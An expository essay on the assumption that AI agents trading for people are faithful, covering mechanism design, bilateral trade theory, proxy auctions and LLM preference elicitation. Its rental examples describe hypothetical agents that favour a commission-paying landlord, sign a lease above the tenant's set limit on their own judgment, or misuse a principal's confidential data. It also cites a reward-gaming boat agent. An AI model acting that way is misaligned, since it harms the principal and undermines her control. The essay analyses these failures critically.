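# The assumption of faithful agents in mechanism design and bargaining through AI agents

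## Mechanism design, bargaining and the place of the agent

Many economic models in which AI systems buy, sell or bargain for people rely on the assumption of faithful agents. Under this assumption, each AI system knows what the person or firm behind it wants, pursues that competently and has the authority to close a deal. The assumption often goes unstated because the models build on mechanism design and bargaining theory, which economists developed for people who act for themselves.

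Mechanism design is the study of rules for reaching decisions among people who each know something the others don't. Leonid Hurwicz, who started the field in 1960, defined a mechanism as a system of communication in which participants send messages and a pre-set rule assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. In an auction, the messages are bids, and the outcome is who gets the object and how much each participant pays. A shop with price tags is also a mechanism, in which the buyer's only messages are "yes" and "no".

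The best outcome depends on facts that the participants know and whoever writes the rules does not. A participant's private information is called her type. A buyer's type is how much the object is worth to her, and a seller's is the least he would accept. In a direct mechanism, each participant's message is a report of her type, but nothing forces her to report it truthfully. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) stressed in *Mechanism Design Theory*, when it gave Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson the economics prize, that participants will be truthful only if it is in their own interest.

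### When truth is the best report

The second-price auction is the standard example of a mechanism in which bidders do best by bidding truthfully. An auctioneer collects sealed bids, gives the object to the highest bidder and charges her the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth 100 to a bidder. If the highest rival bid is 80, any bid above 80 wins and costs her 80, so bidding 90 saves her nothing, and bidding 70 forgoes a gain of 20. If the highest rival bid is 110, she can win only by paying 10 more than the painting is worth to her. Because her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays, bidding 100 is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the others do.

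A strategy is dominant if it is best whatever the others do. A direct mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible if truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for every participant. This property is demanding, but it is convenient for a bidder because she does not need to predict what her rivals will do.

If the winner instead pays her own bid, a bid of 100 can no longer gain her anything, so she bids less, by an amount that depends on how she expects the others to bid. Suppose there are two bidders whose values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and one of them always bids half his value. If the other has value v and bids b (up to 1/2), she wins with probability 2b and gains v − b when she wins. Her expected gain, 2b(v − b), is largest at b = v/2. Bidding half one's value is therefore the best response to a rival who does the same, so it is an equilibrium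 for both bidders to do so.

Bayesian incentive compatibility is a weaker notion that relies on expectations of this kind. It requires that truthful reporting maximise each participant's expected gain, given her beliefs about the others' types and assuming that they report truthfully too. If her beliefs are wrong, reporting truthfully may no longer be her best choice.

People must also be willing to take part. A mechanism is individually rational if no participant does worse by joining than by staying out. In Bayesian models, economists usually impose this condition once a participant knows her own type but nobody else's, so she may sometimes lose as long as she doesn't expect to lose overall.

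By the revelation principle, an incentive-compatible direct mechanism can replicate any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism. Suppose the auctioneer in the pay-your-bid auction asks each bidder for her value and enters half of it as her bid. If she answers honestly, she gets exactly the bid she would have chosen. Lying would get her some other bid, which she could have made before and had no reason to prefer. So honesty is optimal, and the outcomes are the same as before. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) makes the same argument by contradiction, noting that anyone with a reason to lie to the direct mechanism "would have had an incentive to lie to himself" in the original game.

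Because of the revelation principle, theorists need only search the direct, incentive-compatible mechanisms to find the best possible one or to prove that none exists. But the construction copies only one chosen equilibrium, and a mechanism may have others that are worse.

### Bilateral trade

The simplest bargaining problem has one seller, one buyer and one object. The object is worth c to the seller and v to the buyer. Trade at price p gives the seller p − c and the buyer v − p. Their combined gain is v − c at any price, so the price only determines how they divide it. An efficient mechanism would produce trade exactly when v exceeds c, but each side knows only its own value. In the textbook version, v and c are independent and uniform on [0,1]. Trade is then worthwhile half the time, and the expected gain would be 1/6 if every worthwhile trade happened.

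Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that this is impossible under fairly general conditions. Suppose that the two values are independent, that each has a continuous, positive probability density over some interval, and that the interiors of the two intervals overlap. Suppose also that both traders are risk-neutral and that money adds to or subtracts from their utility one for one. Then no mechanism that is Bayesian incentive compatible and individually rational, and that runs without outside money, produces trade in exactly the cases where v exceeds c. By the revelation principle, the result covers every bargaining procedure, as long as the traders play an equilibrium of it.

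In the uniform case, Myerson and Satterthwaite derive from the incentive and participation constraints that the average gap between v and c among pairs who trade must be at least 1/2. If all worthwhile trades went through, the average gap would be only 1/3, so some worthwhile trades with small gaps must be given up. An organiser could copy the second-price auction by charging the buyer c and paying the seller v, so that neither side's report affects its own price. Both would then report honestly and every worthwhile trade would occur, but the organiser would lose v − c on each trade. The expected shortfall is 1/6, which equals the minimum subsidy that Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate.

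The impossibility theorem depends on its conditions. Without individual rationality, a mechanism due to d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet achieves full efficiency with no subsidy, though some types would prefer not to participate. Without continuous densities, the theorem can fail. If the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, with equal odds, the rule "trade at price 2 if both agree" is fully efficient. The impossibility returns if even a little probability is spread over the whole of the intervals [1, 4] and [0, 3]. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption about money and show that efficient trade becomes possible if the traders' utility functions do not respond too strongly to their private information.

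*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses a natural procedure in which the buyer and seller each write down a price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade halfway between the two prices. Otherwise the seller keeps the object.

If both wrote down their true numbers, every worthwhile trade would happen. But a buyer facing a seller who honestly asks her cost c does better by bidding below his value v. In the uniform case, a bid of b earns him vb − 3b²/4 on average, so the honest bid, b = v, earns v²/4, while a bid of 2v/3 earns v²/3, a third more. The seller has a similar incentive to overstate her cost. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) explains that by asking slightly more than her cost, she loses only trades that were worth next to nothing to her and gets a better price in the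 rest.

When both sides shade, there is a linear equilibrium in which the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4 and the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12. The seller's asks are then uniform between 1/4 and 11/12, so the derivative of the buyer's expected gain with respect to his bid b is proportional to v + 1/8 − 3b/2. This is zero at b = 2v/3 + 1/12, which is therefore the best response for any buyer with a chance of trading.

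The buyer and seller trade exactly when the buyer's value v is at least c + 1/4, where c is the seller's cost. A seller with cost 0.3 asks 0.45, a buyer with value 0.8 bids about 0.62, and they trade at about 0.53. If the cost is 0.5 and the value 0.7, the ask is 0.58 and the bid 0.55, so they do not trade and lose a gain of 0.2. The expected gain is 9/64, or 84 per cent of the possible 1/6. Of the worthwhile trades, 7 in 16 fail, but these are the ones with the least to gain.

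Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, in the uniform case, the largest expected gain from trade that any equilibrium of a voluntary, unsubsidised procedure can yield is 9/64. In the corresponding direct mechanism, the traders report their values honestly and trade if v ≥ c + 1/4, at the price (v + c + 1/2)/3. The required gap of 1/4 is now part of the rule instead of a result of the traders' bids.

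| Procedure (uniform case) | Trade happens when | Expected gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade | v > c | 1/6 | 100% |
| Split the difference, linear equilibrium | v ≥ c + 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | c ≤ 1/2 < v | 1/8 | 75% |
| Broker who maximises own profit | v ≥ c + 1/2 | 1/12 | 50% |

Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, point out that a fixed price gives up only about 9 per cent of the possible gain compared with the best mechanism. In return, each trader has a dominant strategy, which is to accept if the price suits them. Under the best mechanism, traders need correct beliefs about the other side and about the other side's beliefs. Trading at a fixed price takes almost no skill, much less than trading in the split-the-difference auction, and this difference will matter once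 somebody else does the trading.

The bottom row comes from Myerson and Satterthwaite's analysis of a middleman who controls the only channel between the two sides. To profit, he has to restrict trade, which eliminates half the possible gains from trade.

The split-the-difference auction also looks better in the uniform case than it does in general. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction*, showed that the auction can have many equilibria, and that these are inefficient for generic beliefs about the other side. People still seem to trade fairly well under it. Across the eight experiments in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, subjects captured a large portion of the gains from trade, and their bids roughly followed the linear strategies.

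### Sending an agent

In every result so far, the same person knows the type, sends the message and is affected by the outcome. Delegation to an AI system divides these roles between the person and the system.

It also makes the terminology confusing. Mechanism designers have long used "agent" for a participant who acts for herself. Newer work on AI, such as *The Coasean Singularity?* by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, uses it for software that acts on behalf of somebody else, called the principal. Dube's preprint *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) keeps the old usage, calling the people "agents" and the AI system a "proxy". Here, a principal is the person or firm with something to gain or lose, an agent is the AI system that deals for the principal, and a participant deals for herself.

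With agents, the game has two stages. The principal first reports to the agent what she wants, truthfully or not. The agent then turns the report into a message, such as a bid, and sends it to the mechanism. The outcome applies to the principal, who pays the price and owns the object. If t is a report, π the rule by which an agent turns reports into messages, and g the mechanism, then a buyer and a seller who both delegate face the outcome g(π_B(t_B), π_S(t_S)). Dube calls this combination the wrapped mechanism. A fixed rule simplifies how a language model behaves, since its bids may vary between runs, but the same analysis works with averages.

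In the earlier example, the buyer's value is 0.8 and the seller's cost is 0.3. If the buyer's agent applies the equilibrium formula, the price is about 0.53. If it bids the full 0.8 while the seller's agent still asks 0.45, the price is 0.625, so the buyer pays about 0.09 more, even though neither the auction nor the buyer's instructions have changed. An observer who knew the formula could spot this failure, because the formula never produces a bid above 0.75. But if a buyer's value is 0.7 and the agent bids 0.7, the bid is identical to that of a buyer with a value of 0.925 whose agent applies the formula.

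An agent of this sort looks much like the auctioneer who offered to bid half of each participant's reported value on their behalf. But honest reporting was safe in the revelation principle because the rule applied to each report was the participant's own equilibrium strategy. An AI agent's rule comes from its developer, its training and whoever deploys it. As Dube observes, the agent's objective may differ from the principal's, so honest reporting to it needs a separate argument.

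The impossibility theorem is harder to avoid. For the principals, the agents and the mechanism together form another mechanism, in which the messages are the principals' reports to their agents. If principals choose their reports strategically, can decline to take part and receive no subsidy, then no pair of agents, however sophisticated, can raise the expected gain in the uniform case above 9/64 in equilibrium. Agents could exceed that figure only if their principals told them the truth even when lying would benefit them.

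### Why economists model markets of AI agents

Economists are interested in markets with AI agents mainly because of transaction costs, the effort of finding a counterparty, agreeing terms and checking that the other side keeps to them. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to do much of this work at very low marginal cost. An agent can collect and compare many quotes at once, where a person would look at a few. It can also bargain for longer. Classic bargaining models assume that people are impatient because haggling takes up their time. An agent is limited by computing power instead, and it can run many negotiations in parallel and start them months early.

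AI agents may also make it easier for people to state their preferences. This matters for mechanism design because some mechanisms that work very well in theory need more information than people will supply. Deferred acceptance, Gale and Shapley's 1962 matching procedure, requires a ranking of all the options, and hardly anyone will rank a thousand jobs or flats. An agent that could build the ranking from a one-paragraph description would make the procedure practical in far more markets.

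Bilateral trade with private values has also become a test for the agents themselves. In the preprint *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) have language models act as the buyer and the seller, using alternating offers instead of sealed bids.

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) caution against reusing the old theorems by simply replacing each participant with an AI agent. They accept that agents could bring markets closer to the frictionless ideal of the textbooks. But nobody can specify a person's preferences completely, so agents may choose things people don't want. This can distort purchases, and also prices if the agents' errors share a common bias.

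## What it means for an agent to be faithful

Hadfield and Koh warn about agents that do not know exactly what people want. An agent that does know can still fail its principal by bargaining badly or working for the other side. Shahidi and colleagues expect consumers to want "capable, knowledgeable, and faithful agents", where "faithful" means that the agent uses its knowledge for its principal's benefit. In economic models, the assumption of faithful agents covers all three qualities, and also that the agent stays within its limits and keeps its principal's secrets.

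### The parts of faithfulness

Suppose a tenant asks an AI agent to rent her a flat for at most 1,000 a month.

An agent knows a tenant's preferences if it would rank the leases it might obtain exactly as she would. The ranking has to include gambles, such as holding out for a cheaper flat that somebody else may take. For example, a tenant might ask for "somewhere quiet", and the agent might find a flat on a street without traffic and get the rent down to 900. But she meant quiet neighbours, and the man upstairs plays the drums. The agent worked only for her and bargained well, but it misunderstood her preferences.

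An agent is loyal if it aims only at what it believes its principal wants. The belief may be wrong, so the agent that chose the flat below the drummer was loyal. Suppose the agent finds two flats, one for 900 and the other for 980, and correctly judges that its principal would like them equally apart from the price. The landlord of the more expensive flat pays the agent's provider a commission. The agent chooses that flat and skilfully negotiates the price down to 950. The principal pays 50 more than she needed to because the agent was disloyal and favoured that landlord.

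An agent is competent if, given what it could find out, no other available strategy would have served its aim better on average. For example, an agent may be renting a flat for a tenant. The landlord would accept 850 but asks for 950 and falsely claims to have three other applicants. The agent accepts at once, although it could have checked and found that the flat had stood empty for months. The agent is loyal and knows what the tenant wants, but the landlord outbargained it because it was not competent.

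An agent's competence is relative to its own aim, so the agent that favoured a landlord may have been fully competent. The tenant pays 950 whether her agent earned a commission or fell for a bluff, so she can't tell from the rent alone which happened. To find out, she would have to check whether the agent chooses differently when no landlord offers a commission.

An agent keeps within its mandate if it takes only the steps its principal has allowed, even when others look better. Suppose a tenant's agent finds a flat that she would gladly rent for 1,200, and signs the lease at 1,040, which is above the limit she set. She has a bargain by her own preferences, but the agent has exceeded its mandate. People set limits because they can't be sure that an agent's knowledge, loyalty and competence are perfect. A limit gives no protection if the agent drops it whenever its own calculations favour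 doing so, because those calculations may be wrong. In this case the agent could have asked her before signing. Shahidi and colleagues regard knowing when to act alone and when to defer to the principal as a central problem in designing agents.

An agent keeps its principal's confidences if it shares and uses what it has learned from her only in ways she has allowed. An agent that tells a landlord her present lease ends on Friday gives him little reason to lower the rent, though this may be plain incompetence. But an agent could also get her the best possible rent and still break her confidence a year later, by using what it knows about her income while setting rents for her landlord. According to the Boise State University textbook *Duties and Stakeholder Theory*, the law forbids human agents to use confidential information for their own purposes or in ways that harm the principal, even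 if the information has nothing to do with their assignment.

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) quantify part of this division. They measure an agent's alignment by how closely its payoffs match its principal's across all outcomes, after rescaling both so that only preferences count. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite ones score 0. Capability is the share of its attainable payoff that the agent secures, judged by its own objective. If, given what everyone else does, the agent could get anything from 0 to 10 and it gets 7, its capability is 0.7. They require that any level of alignment can occur with any level of capability.

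Their alignment score does not distinguish an agent that misunderstands the tenant's tastes from one that earns a commission from a landlord, since both rank the options differently from the tenant. The distinction hardly matters for the loss on a single lease. But the tenant can correct a misunderstanding by explaining her preferences better, which won't stop an agent from favouring a landlord.

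Perfect scores for every agent do not guarantee good results. In an example from Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway worth 6 and a coast road worth 2. Congestion costs each car 3 if both take the motorway and 2 if both take the coast road. Suppose each passenger's values match their car's. The motorway is then better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If one car took the coast road instead, the passengers would get 4 on average. Sourbut and colleagues prove that this shortfall can be arbitrarily large even when each agent serves its own principal perfectly. Similarly, perfectly faithful agents playing the linear equilibrium of the split-the-difference auction would still miss some worthwhile trades.

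### Authority

None of these qualities gives an agent the power to close a deal. A loyal agent may fail to secure a flat because the letting website refuses applications from software, or because the landlord doubts that the agent's acceptance binds the tenant. Conversely, an agent with her bank details and electronic signature may be able to commit her to a flat that earns it a commission.

Authority also differs from the mandate. The mandate is between the tenant and her agent, and she has set it at 1,000. The law determines whether a lease at 1,040 binds her anyway. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a human agent has actual authority when he reasonably believes, from what his principal has conveyed to him, that she wishes him to act as he does, regardless of how well he serves her.

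### Knowing what the principal wants

Shahidi and colleagues divide failures to learn a principal's preferences into two kinds. Articulation limits arise when the principal cannot state her preferences fully or consistently. Synthesis limits arise when the agent misinterprets what she does state, by drawing a faulty inference or making something up. The flat below the drummer involves both, because the tenant's request for "somewhere quiet" was vague and the agent guessed what it meant instead of asking. A better language model would make fewer bad guesses, but the tenant would still lack the time or patience to describe everything she cares about.

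In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a comment on their chapter, Rothschild objects that such failures often aren't the agent's fault, because people's understanding of their own preferences can be imprecise, latent or still evolving. He suggests that an agent may do more good by helping them discover what they want. He would also judge agents against what people manage on their own, not against a near-omniscient ideal.

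If he is right, the definition of knowledge above sometimes doesn't apply, because there is no settled ranking for the agent to match. This is also a problem for mechanism design, which treats a participant's type as fixed before the mechanism starts. Loyalty becomes harder to check too, because an agent that earns a commission on a flat might help the tenant discover that she likes that flat. Rothschild's distinction between assisting and transacting is useful here. A tenant who gets a shortlist can still find out at the viewing that she hates low ceilings and turn the flat down, but if the agent has already signed the lease, she finds out too late.

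How much an agent needs to know varies widely. Shahidi and colleagues compare a home seller, who mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, with a buyer, who may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the age of the building. They expect people to adopt agents sooner where preferences have few dimensions. In the standard model of bilateral trade, a principal's type is a single number, so the agent needs to know about as little as possible.

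In *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, Liang (2025) works out how errors accumulate as the number of dimensions grows. Her main example is dating, but she also applies the model to hiring and to buying a home. Each person is a point with k coordinates, one for each attribute. The searcher is at the centre of a ball of radius 1, and the other people are at random points inside it. The searcher wants the closest possible match. She can either meet m people and choose the closest, or use a platform on which an AI clone represents each person, with an independent random error in every attribute. The platform picks the candidate whose clone is closest to the searcher's clone, but her payoff depends on the distance between the real people.

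With a single attribute, the closest of m people she meets is on average 1/(m + 1) away from her. A platform with unlimited candidates can find a clone that matches hers exactly, but this only means that the errors cancel the real difference between the two people. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, that difference averages about 0.056, so meeting 17 people is better than using the platform, however many candidates it has. Liang proves that some finite number of meetings is always better than using the platform, whatever the number of attributes.

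Her main theorem is that with enough attributes, the number falls to two. In a ball with many dimensions, nearly all points lie close to the surface. With k attributes, a random stranger is on average k/(k + 1) away, and choosing the closer of two strangers reduces that distance by k/((2k + 1)(k + 1)), or roughly 1/(2k). The platform also improves on a random stranger, but Liang shows that its advantage shrinks faster than 1/k. In her simulation, with an error variance of 0.05 and 10,000 candidates, two meetings start to do better than the platform at about 150 attributes.

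With 150 attributes, meeting two people is little better than meeting one, since a random stranger is on average 0.993 away and the better of two is 0.990 away. If the clones were perfect, the best of 10,000 candidates would be about 0.94 away, which is a modest improvement. The clones' errors remove nearly all of this benefit from the large pool.

The theorem also depends on how the errors scale with the number of attributes. Liang keeps the error in each attribute the same size, but because the ball's radius is fixed, people's real differences in each attribute shrink as attributes are added. At 150 attributes, those differences have a standard deviation of about 0.08, while the errors have one of about 0.22. If the errors shrank too and stayed well below the differences, a large enough platform would still beat two meetings, though the pool needed would grow quickly with the number of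 attributes.

Liang cautions that the result matters only if people care about many attributes that a few core ones do not predict. She also assumes that people judge a match perfectly when they meet, which Rothschild would doubt. In her model, a larger pool has limited value, but greater accuracy can reduce the expected distance to the best match on an unlimited platform toward zero.

In an extension, Liang gives the platform more data about one group of people than about another that is otherwise identical. As the pool grows, the searcher's chance of matching with someone from the group with more data converges to a value above one half, and with many attributes it approaches certainty. In a market, agents could similarly favour sellers whose goods are easy for software to assess. This would look like disloyalty, even though every agent was trying to serve only its principal.

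### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Developers also face an articulation problem when they train an agent, because they have to specify what counts as success. Hadfield and Koh compare this to writing a contract, an analogy from *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018). A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation, giving the agent an incentive to do what the principal wants. Real contracts are incomplete because people can't foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify some facts.

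Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart to each of these in reward functions, the scores that developers use to train AI systems. Developers overlook situations, save on engineering and want some things that no known technique can teach. A system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game learned to go in circles hitting the targets that gave points, and never finished the race. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would have to cover every possible input-output pair.

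According to contract theory, it can also be a mistake to reward whatever is easiest to measure. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may neglect to teach creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. Similarly, a letting agent that a developer trains mainly on the discounts it obtains might haggle very well but rent the wrong flats.

The analogy has limits, several of which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss. A human agent has his own interests, which the contract has to offset. An AI system gets its objective from its designer, so in principle the two share a goal. They conflict only because the system pursues the stated reward, which differs from what people value. Economists sometimes solve the problem with human agents by having the principal sell the firm to the agent, who then keeps all the profit from running it well. The AI counterpart would be to give the system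 the true human utility function, which nobody can write down. The parties to a contract may also haggle over its terms or leave gaps in it on purpose, but people don't usually think of machines as haggling over their rewards.

Another difference is that people have reasons outside a contract to respect terms it leaves unstated. If a contract pays a removal man for each box he carries across a room and does not mention a vase in the way, he will still walk around the vase. He knows that if he breaks it, he may have to pay for the damage, lose his job or feel ashamed. A robot whose reward covers only boxes will ignore the vase. Language models trained on human writing can often guess at unstated terms, but they do not face the same penalties for ignoring them.

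The analogy also fits the tenant's case awkwardly, because Hadfield and Koh treat the designer as the principal, and the tenant did not design her agent. She gives it an incomplete request, and it fills the gaps according to its training. A developer specified that training, also incompletely and perhaps with other interests in mind. Hadfield and Koh conclude that although AI agents optimise, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". A principal therefore cannot tell whether an agent is loyal from the objective its developer intended.

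### Ideas close to faithfulness

Incentive compatibility is a property of a mechanism's rules, while faithfulness is a property of the agent that sends the messages. A second-price auction is still incentive compatible when an agent bids too low and its principal loses the painting as a result. A faithful agent can also take part in a mechanism that does not reward truthful reports. In the pay-your-bid auction with two bidders, it would bid half its principal's value, as she would if she understood the auction.

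Both ideas leave open whether the operator follows the published rules. Suppose the two highest bids in a second-price auction are 100 and 80. An auctioneer who can see them might invent a rival bid of 99 and charge the winner 99 instead of 80. The winner then pays 19 more than she should, even though her agent made the best possible bid for the announced auction.

Honesty towards the other side can conflict with loyalty. If a landlord asks whether the tenant could pay 1,000, a truthful "yes" may raise her rent and reveals something she told her agent in confidence. The agent can decline to answer without lying, but it might get her a lower rent by claiming that she can't afford more than 900. If the tenant forbids her agent to lie, honesty is part of its mandate, and it can be both honest and faithful. If she would prefer it to bluff but the developer has trained it never to do so, it is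 not wholly loyal to her, though landlords benefit. Bidding half one's value in an auction doesn't raise this problem, because nobody there takes a bid as a statement of what the painting is worth to the bidder.

Computer scientists who work on mechanism design use the word "faithful" differently. *Distributed Implementations of Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms* (Parkes and Shneidman, 2004) studies a family of mechanisms that includes the second-price auction. In the paper's version, participants do some of the computing, though a central authority still enforces the outcome. If bidders help work out who has won, each would like to understate the highest rival bid, both to win and to pay less. The designer therefore gives every participant an algorithm to follow. The implementation is faithful if no participant can gain by departing from her algorithm while the others follow theirs, even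 if she knows their private values.

In this literature, participants are faithful when they follow the designer's specification, and they do so because it is in their interest. Shneidman and Parkes (2004), in *Specification Faithfulness in Networks with Rational Nodes*, ask whether a node, a self-interested participant in a computer network, would follow a specification if it had the choice. Shneidman, Parkes and Massoulié (2004), in *Faithfulness in Internet Algorithms*, suggest that the designer of a faithful system could hand out the software and tell users, "Feel free to modify this client as you see fit", because no modification would benefit them. They found several weaknesses in the file-sharing program BitTorrent by this standard.

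If a user alters a file-sharing program so that it downloads files without uploading any, the program is loyal to her but unfaithful to the protocol. Shneidman and colleagues treat a node's software as an expression of the node's strategy, so they don't need to ask whether the software serves its user. An AI agent, however, may follow or abandon a protocol for reasons unrelated to its principal's interests.

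## Models that assume faithful agents, and what the assumption gives them

Models of markets with AI agents often set aside the possibility that an agent acts for reasons unrelated to its principal's interests. They take a mechanism that works well for people who act for themselves, put an agent in front of each person, and conclude that it will work as well for the people behind the agents. The argument has four premises:

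- The principal's preferences reach the agent.
- The agent acts on those preferences, and does so competently.
- The agent's acts bind the principal.
- The mechanism has some good property for participants who act on their true preferences.

Therefore principals who send agents enjoy that property.

The premise about the mechanism is a theorem if someone has proved it for that mechanism. The other premises are assumptions about people, software and the law, and a proof about the mechanism can't establish them.

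In a second-price auction, truthful bidding remains a dominant strategy however badly an agent bids. But this doesn't help a principal whose agent bids too low and loses the item, or bids too high and pays more than the item is worth to her. If the agent's bid doesn't bind her, she can refuse to pay any price she dislikes, so the seller can't rely on the bids.

A principal may also misreport her preferences to her agent on purpose, which sometimes pays even when the agent is loyal.

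In some mechanisms, the argument holds only if everybody else's agents are faithful too. In the split-the-difference auction, the buyer's equilibrium bid is a best response only to a seller who inflates her cost as the equilibrium prescribes. If the seller's agent instead asks a price equal to her true cost, a buyer's agent that plays the equilibrium strategy exactly bids 1/12 too much.

### Proxies that the rules control

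The argument is safest where the auction's rules dictate what the agent does. Some internet auctions let a bidder give her maximum bid to a program that then bids for her. *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2002) proposes a version for auctions of several objects at once, where bidders may want packages such as neighbouring radio licences. In this ascending proxy auction, everyone must bid through a proxy.

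Each bidder tells her proxy how much every package is worth to her. The auction then runs in rounds. If a bidder is not among the provisional winners, her proxy places whichever new bid would leave her best off according to the values she reported. The auctioneer considers all the bids so far and picks the combination that raises the most money, accepting at most one bid from each bidder. The auction ends when no proxy has a worthwhile bid left to make.

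Suppose a regulator sells an eastern and a western licence. A national operator values the pair at 10 and either licence alone at nothing, while an eastern and a western operator each value their own region's licence at 8. The national operator's proxy stops bidding at 10, when the regional proxies have each bid about 5, so the regional operators win and pay about 10 between them. The Vickrey auction, which generalises the second-price auction, charges each winner only for the loss that its presence causes the other bidders. In that auction, each regional operator would pay 2, and the regulator would get 4 for licences that the national operator would have bought for 10.

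An outcome is in the core if no group of participants could do better by making a separate deal among themselves. The Vickrey outcome in this example is not in the core, because the regulator and the national operator could both do better by trading at 7. In a later chapter, *Ascending Proxy Auctions*, Ausubel and Milgrom prove that their auction always ends in the core for the preferences that bidders reported. By the end, each proxy has made every bid that its bidder, according to her report, would like at least as much as the result she got. If some group could have offered the seller a better deal, the auctioneer would already have had their bids and accepted them.

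The proof requires that proxies never skip a bid. If the western operator's proxy stopped bidding at 1, the national operator would win both licences for about 9, although they are worth 16 to the regional operators. This can't happen in the auction, because the rules fix what each proxy bids and a bidder can't substitute a program of her own. The auctioneer also treats the proxy's bids as the bidder's own. The design guarantees that agents act on the preferences they receive and that their actions bind the bidders they represent.

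Faithful agents do not guarantee truthful reports, and Ausubel and Milgrom caution that their theorem leaves open whether reported preferences even resemble the real ones. In the example, the eastern operator could pay about 3 instead of 5 by telling its proxy that the licence is worth only 3. Truthful reporting is an equilibrium if the goods are substitutes for every bidder, meaning roughly that a higher price for one licence never reduces a bidder's demand for another. The licences are not substitutes for the national operator, which wants both or neither. Ausubel and Milgrom show that the auction can still reach the core for the true preferences in an equilibrium where each bidder subtracts a suitable profit target from all its values before reporting them. But this equilibrium assumes that the bidders know one another's values.

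### Rankings that nobody would write

Auction rules do not control an agent that a bidder brings from outside, and the rules of deferred acceptance do not control the agents that Shahidi and colleagues hope will write people's rankings.

In a job market where workers propose, each worker first applies to the job at the top of her ranking. Every employer with one vacancy provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the others, who apply to their next choices. When the rejections stop, the provisional matches become final. The result is stable, meaning no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their own matches. Ranking jobs truthfully is also a dominant strategy for the workers.

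The algorithm guarantees a stable match only for the rankings it receives. Suppose a worker would most like a job at a museum, and the museum would rather have her than anybody else. She tells her agent what she wants in a paragraph that mentions "variety", so the agent ranks a consultancy first, and the consultancy hires her. The match is stable under the submitted rankings, but the worker and the museum would prefer each other to the matches they got, which is what the algorithm is supposed to prevent. If the agent had ranked the museum first and made an error further down the list, she would still have got the museum job.

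She might also have made mistakes ranking the jobs herself, or given up after ten. The agent may well be an improvement, but that depends on how well it ranks jobs, which Gale and Shapley's proof does not cover.

Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) provide some evidence on this in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*. They asked people to describe, in their own words, their preferences among roles they might be assigned. A language model converted the descriptions into numerical utilities, which the researchers used in several allocation mechanisms. One was the Hylland–Zeckhauser mechanism, which requires people to state how strongly they prefer one role to another as well as which they prefer.

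Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to go further and discover preferences that people haven't stated. For example, an agent might notice that a home buyer keeps favouring houses that have large windows and are near parks. The buyer can't correct an inferred preference unless the agent tells her about it.

*Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) describes the conversation between principal and agent in more detail, for auctions where bidders can bid on packages of items. The auctioneer collects a list of packages and values from each proxy, then computes an allocation and matching prices. If a bidder is dissatisfied, their proxy asks them more questions and updates its list, and the process repeats until every bidder is satisfied. A conventional proxy learns only from structured questions, such as what a particular package is worth,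 but a language model can also ask open questions and estimate the value of packages that nobody has mentioned.

Huang and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and 27 simulated bidders. The bidders competed in groups of three for six items, such as tablets and headphones, jams, or scooters and bicycles. With conventional proxies, the auction needed about ten exchanges between each bidder and her proxy to reach 75 per cent of the highest possible total value. Proxies that estimated missing values needed four exchanges, and those that also began with an open question needed two.

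Huang and colleagues had the proxies cut every estimated value by a quarter before reporting it, because an overestimate could make a bidder pay more than a package was worth to her. However, if one bidder's proxy correctly estimates a package at 100 and reports 75, while another bidder has stated a value of 80, the package provisionally goes to the wrong bidder. Another round of questions would correct the mistake, but the proxies are meant to reduce the number of questions.

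Huang and colleagues assume that bidders and proxies communicate truthfully. They suggest that free-form language may discourage lying, since it is hard to work out which lie would help. Their experiment also made it unusually easy for bidders to convey their preferences. GPT-4o mini played both the bidders and the proxies. Each bidder's description included dollar values for some packages and a procedure for valuing the rest, and the program stored a complete set of values in advance to keep the bidder's answers consistent. Real bidders would probably know their preferences less precisely and need more than two exchanges with the proxy.

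In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025), Soumalias and colleagues take a similar approach to assigning students to courses. They argue that the approach reduces the mental effort of participating and could make complicated mechanisms more accessible, but they expect careful study before anyone deploys such a mechanism.

### Selling an idea without giving it away

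In these examples, agents make an existing mechanism easier to use. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) instead uses them to enable a trade that would otherwise not happen. An inventor who wants to sell an idea has to show it to the buyer, who can then use it without paying. Patents and non-disclosure agreements help, but they are expensive to enforce and misuse is hard to prove.

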